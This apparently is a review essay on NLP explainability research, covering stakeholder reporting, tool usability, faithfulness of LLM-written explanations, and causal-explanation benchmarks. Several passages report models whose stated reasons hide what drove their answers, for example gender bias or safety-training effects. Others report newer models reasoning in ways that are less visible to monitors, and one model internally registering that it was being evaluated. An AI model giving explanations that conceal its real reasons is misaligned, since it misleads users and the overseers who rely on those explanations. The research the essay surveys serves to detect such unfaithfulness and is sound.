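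The data give some support to Calderon and Reichart's reasoning, although both have worked on causal methods and might be explaining the numbers to suit their own preferences. Causal methods are uncommon even in NLP, so other fields have had few to borrow. There were 167 mechanistic papers in NLP, but hardly anyone in other fields took up those methods. Neuroscientists do look inside models when they have a reason to, which suggests that people outside NLP can overcome the technical difficulty, though neuroscientists may be better prepared for it than most physicians or sociologists.

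Still, a shortage of usable tools could also explain much of why mechanistic interpretability is rare outside NLP. A paper on neurons doesn't necessarily come with software that a psychologist can install. Calderon and Reichart think many people outside NLP choose SHAP and LIME for the wrong reason, which is that the tools are familiar and have well-documented code. A lack of convenient software could likewise keep mechanistic methods rare. Calderon and Reichart also urge NLP researchers to explore whether mechanistic interpretability could be adapted for other fields, which suggests they haven't ruled out demand for it there.

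Access may also partly explain why natural-language explanations are popular among outside papers that mention LLMs. A researcher who uses ChatGPT can ask it for its reasons but can't inspect its neurons. Getting these explanations takes no extra effort, even for researchers who might have preferred another method.

A count of papers cannot show which reading is right, because both predict low use. The most direct evidence would be an experiment that gave physicians or social scientists several kinds of explanation, with equally good software and support for each. It would record which ones they chose and whether they made better decisions. If they still ignored explanations of the model's internals, low interest would be the better reading.

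A simpler test is to check whether use outside NLP rises after somebody releases an easy tool for a method, which would suggest that supply had been limiting use. Another is to look at papers that NLP researchers wrote with people from other fields about models with publicly available weights. These teams have the skills and access to use mechanistic methods. If they use them as rarely as everyone else outside NLP, supply is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

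## What should researchers change, and does later evidence support the advice?

Calderon and Reichart end their survey by advising NLP researchers to say who their methods are for, write code that non-technical people can use, and find out whether models' written explanations are faithful. They also advise looking for ways to adapt mechanistic interpretability to other fields and developing more concept-level, causal and self-explaining methods. Most of this advice assumes that people outside NLP would use better tools if somebody built them.

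Later work strongly supports the warning about written explanations. The evidence on causal methods is less supportive, because a method that Calderon and Reichart had earlier found to work best scored poorly on a benchmark they helped to build.

### Naming the users

Calderon and Reichart ask authors to state in a paper's introduction who the stakeholders are, what need the method meets, what its main properties are and where people could apply it. They also suggest demonstrating methods on problems from other fields and publishing in interdisciplinary journals.

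The statement would take authors about a paragraph, and many already write something like it. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the LLM, 76% of the papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical impact, but only 11% included a user study, so authors seem much more willing to describe a use than to test it. The labels are rough, since Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but errors at that rate could not account for so large a difference.

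Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite the survey for its emphasis on stakeholders but propose a harder standard, which judges interpretability work by the decisions it enables. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to do something outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have done. They grade work on how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. A paper that ends by suggesting that its results "could inform safety research" does badly on both criteria.

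Their standard also requires comparing methods with ordinary alternatives. If a developer can correct a model's behaviour by rewording the prompt, a method that alters neurons has to work better than rewording. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering LLMs. Researchers would not have learned this by naming developers as the stakeholders.

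Some researchers think this kind of test is a mistake. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly. When workshop organisers asked David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, for his opinion of the post, he replied with the story of Venetian glassmaking in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). Orgad and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that curiosity should drive at least some research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful action. They say they do not disagree, and that they want the field to keep track of actionability without demanding it of every paper immediately.

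One of Orgad and colleagues' own examples supports Bau's position. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described part of a language model as a memory that looks up stored values. Orgad and colleagues, who include Geva, list that paper among work that recommended no specific action, but they also credit it with motivating later methods for editing what a model knows. A reviewer who applied their checklist strictly in 2021 would have marked the paper down.

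Bau's objection also applies to Calderon and Reichart's milder request. People doing exploratory work may not honestly be able to name any users beyond "other researchers". Reviewers could accept that answer and require a named user only when researchers claim to help physicians or customers. In that case, reviewers should probably also require a test with those users.

### Easier tools

Calderon and Reichart recommend user-friendly code, detailed guides and attractive visualisations. Moshkovitz and colleagues provide some evidence that convenience matters. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explainability method. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing their method, and 52.9% cited ease of implementation or documentation, 47.1% popularity and 29.4% rigorous research backing.

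These percentages correspond to 18, 16 and 10 people. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. The sample also excludes people who have never used such a method, whom Calderon and Reichart most want to reach.

Still, the result fits their view that people choose SHAP and LIME largely for the software. It also suggests a problem with the advice, because if convenience decides what people use, a well-made package will spread a misleading method as quickly as a good one. Of the 34 respondents, 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Convenience is a bad reason to choose either SHAP or a causal method. Researchers should therefore test a method before they package it, and their guides should show users how to check explanations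 of their own models.

### Do models' stated reasons match their real ones?

The most convenient way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Calderon and Reichart call the rapid adoption of these explanations "concerning". They want researchers to establish whether the explanations are faithful and whether they can replace older, better-studied methods.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of a misleading explanation in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

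To measure this more generally, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version from the model under study. This gave them two numbers for each concept: how much changing it shifted the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations cited it as a reason. Their measure of faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

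faithfulness = correlation(effect on the answers, rate of mention in the explanations)

A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and 0 means mentions and effects are unrelated. The table gives average scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | 30 questions about social bias | 30 medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
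| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to show that the oldest model is the most faithful. The medical scores are worrying for all three models. One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental status on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10. A physician who used these explanations to look for errors would have checked concepts that had less influence on the answer.

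An average score can also hide the kind of unfaithfulness. GPT-3.5 scored best on the social-bias questions, but its explanations more often concealed a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed the apparent influence of safety training. For example, when a question asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was "generally incompetent", GPT-4o almost always declined to choose and cited the question's ambiguity. The question was no less ambiguous without the information about wealth, but GPT-4o then frequently chose the man who had asked for help.

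All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, its explanations can leave more out, though neither finding measures faithfulness.

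Calderon and Reichart were therefore right to ask for tests. Their question about replacing older methods is still open because Matton and colleagues did not compare written explanations with SHAP scores for the same answers. A physician could reasonably use a model's stated reasons as suggestions about what to check, but not as a record of what drove the answer.

### Can outsiders use what is inside a model?

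Some uses of mechanistic interpretability would interest people outside NLP. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ahsan and colleagues, including Bau, of demographic bias in LLMs for healthcare. The study used activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this may reveal when a model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details. They also cite Schut and colleagues (2025), who looked inside the game-playing program AlphaZero and found new chess concepts that human grandmasters could learn.

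The chess players are a good counterexample to the idea that non-developers don't care about internals, although AlphaZero is not a language model. The medical study is closer to the survey's subject, but it appeared at an NLP conference and does not show that physicians have adopted the technique. Orgad and colleagues write that adoption is difficult because most methods require specialised knowledge and software, and most need access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that companies often keep private.

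Recent work has reduced the first obstacle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of an LLM to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstruction is accurate only if the description preserves enough information. They used the method at Anthropic to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

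This method turns a model's internal activity into text, which could suit a psychologist far better than a diagram of neurons. However, the text can be plausible without being faithful to that activity. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not explicitly reward faithfulness, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

Lindsey says his team at Anthropic used to concentrate on understanding neural networks completely, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is that people may catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, so tools that inspect its internal activity are needed more urgently.

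These tools have probably not narrowed the gap that Calderon and Reichart found by much yet, because their users at Anthropic are developers and auditors. But Fraser-Taliante and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so researchers in other fields can now try the method without building it themselves. Whether they do will help show if a lack of tools has been holding them back.

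### Concepts and built-in explanations

Calderon and Reichart have followed their own advice to develop concept-level methods. With Ein-Dor, they wrote *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (2025), which uses concepts to explain the preferences of people, LLM judges and the reward models that score an LLM's answers during training. With other colleagues, they have also applied concept-based explanations to detecting dementia. These projects show that the approach has varied uses, but they don't show that people outside their circle want it.

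Calderon and Reichart also call for more self-explaining models. They describe built-in interpretability with little loss of performance as the "holy grail" of NLP, and cite the study that predicted suicide risk from Facebook images as evidence that the loss is avoidable. Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer models that are interpretable by design, but point out that nobody knows how to build many modern models, including LLMs, that way.

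Both views are compatible if the task is narrow enough. Prenosil and colleagues (2025), whom Orgad and colleagues cite, combined GPT-4 with rule-based systems to extract data from clinical records. Radiologists could audit the results and oversee the system. Equivalent rules are much harder to imagine for a chatbot that answers any question.

### A harder test for causal explanations

Restaurant reviews had been an easy test for causal methods. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which Reichart co-wrote, introduced a more demanding benchmark. The benchmark's three datasets contain synthetic interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and personal statements by job applicants. The models being explained predict workplace violence from the interviews, a disease from the forum posts and the applicant's quality from the personal statements.

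For each dataset, Toker and colleagues wrote equations that specify how at least eight concepts influence one another. In the job dataset, for example, gender affects the applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then wrote a text from the concepts' values, an invented persona and a template. To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed one concept's value, recalculated the values that depended on it and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. Changing an applicant's gender could therefore also change their education. The texts average more than 300 words, and there are about 3,200 pairs.

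Because they had both versions of each text, Toker and colleagues could calculate the actual change in a model's prediction and compare it with the change that an explanation method estimated. One measure is the error, where zero is perfect. The other is a score for order-faithfulness, or how often a method ranks two changes correctly. For each possible answer, it checks whether these two differences have the same sign:

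true effect of change 1 − true effect of change 2

estimated effect of change 1 − estimated effect of change 2

Suppose a hiring model gives probabilities for "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding", and we compare a change in experience with a change in education. The numbers are invented.

| | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of experience | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
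| True effect of education | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| True difference | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Estimated effect of experience | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Estimated effect of education | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Estimated difference | −0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The signs agree for "weak" and "qualified" but not for "outstanding", so order-faithfulness is two out of three, or 0.67. Toker and colleagues average this score over many texts and pairs of changes. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

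They tested eight explanation methods on five models. Three were small models trained on the datasets, and the other two were Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, without such training. One method asks an LLM to write the counterfactual. Five use matching, which looks for an existing text similar to the original but with the desired value of the concept. Another erases a concept from the model's internal representations. The last scores the importance of concepts, and they tested it only for global explanations.

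The best method was matching with an encoder, a network that turns texts into numbers, which Toker and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same prediction task. It had an order-faithfulness of 0.74 and an error of 0.34. Counterfactuals written by an LLM had an order-faithfulness of 0.49, about the same as guessing, and an error of 0.55. On the medical posts, their order-faithfulness was only 0.36. This reverses the ranking that Gat and colleagues found on restaurant reviews.

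Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people wrote the earlier counterfactuals. Human annotators and LLMs both make small edits to a text, so an LLM could do well by imitating human editing. In the new benchmark, an LLM that changes an applicant's gender has to guess how that change should affect the applicant's education. Matching avoids the guess because it finds another text produced by the same equations.

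A causal design therefore did not guarantee faithfulness. Gat and colleagues' guarantee for approximate counterfactuals holds only if the errors average to zero, and the LLM's errors here probably did not. But the result is not evidence against causal methods in general, since matching also comes from causal inference.

It may also be somewhat unfair to LLMs. Toker and colleagues argue that their equations need not be realistic, because the aim is to explain a model and not the world. That is a good defence of the true effects they calculate, but a weaker one of the ranking of methods. An LLM editing a real patient's notes can use what it has learned about how symptoms occur together, but this is less useful when researchers have invented the relationships. Matching also needs a collection of suitable texts, which a small clinic might not have.

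The best method's lead also depends on the model being explained, and it nearly disappears for the kind of model most people now use. For a small encoder trained on the same task, the best method scored 0.88 and the next best 0.78. For GPT-4o, the scores were 0.70 and 0.68.

Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how strongly each model reacts to demographic details. They conclude that proprietary LLMs are much less sensitive to these details, probably because of the companies' efforts to reduce bias. GPT-4o was the only proprietary model they tested, and their conclusion doesn't hold for race in the nurse interviews. There, GPT-4o was more sensitive than any of the other four models, with a score of 0.72 compared with a true effect of 0.48 in the data.

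Race also had the third-largest effect on GPT-4o's assessments of job applicants, after work experience and education. The best matching method ranked age third, and the LLM-written counterfactuals ranked socioeconomic status third. An auditor who looked only at the top three concepts from either method would have missed race.
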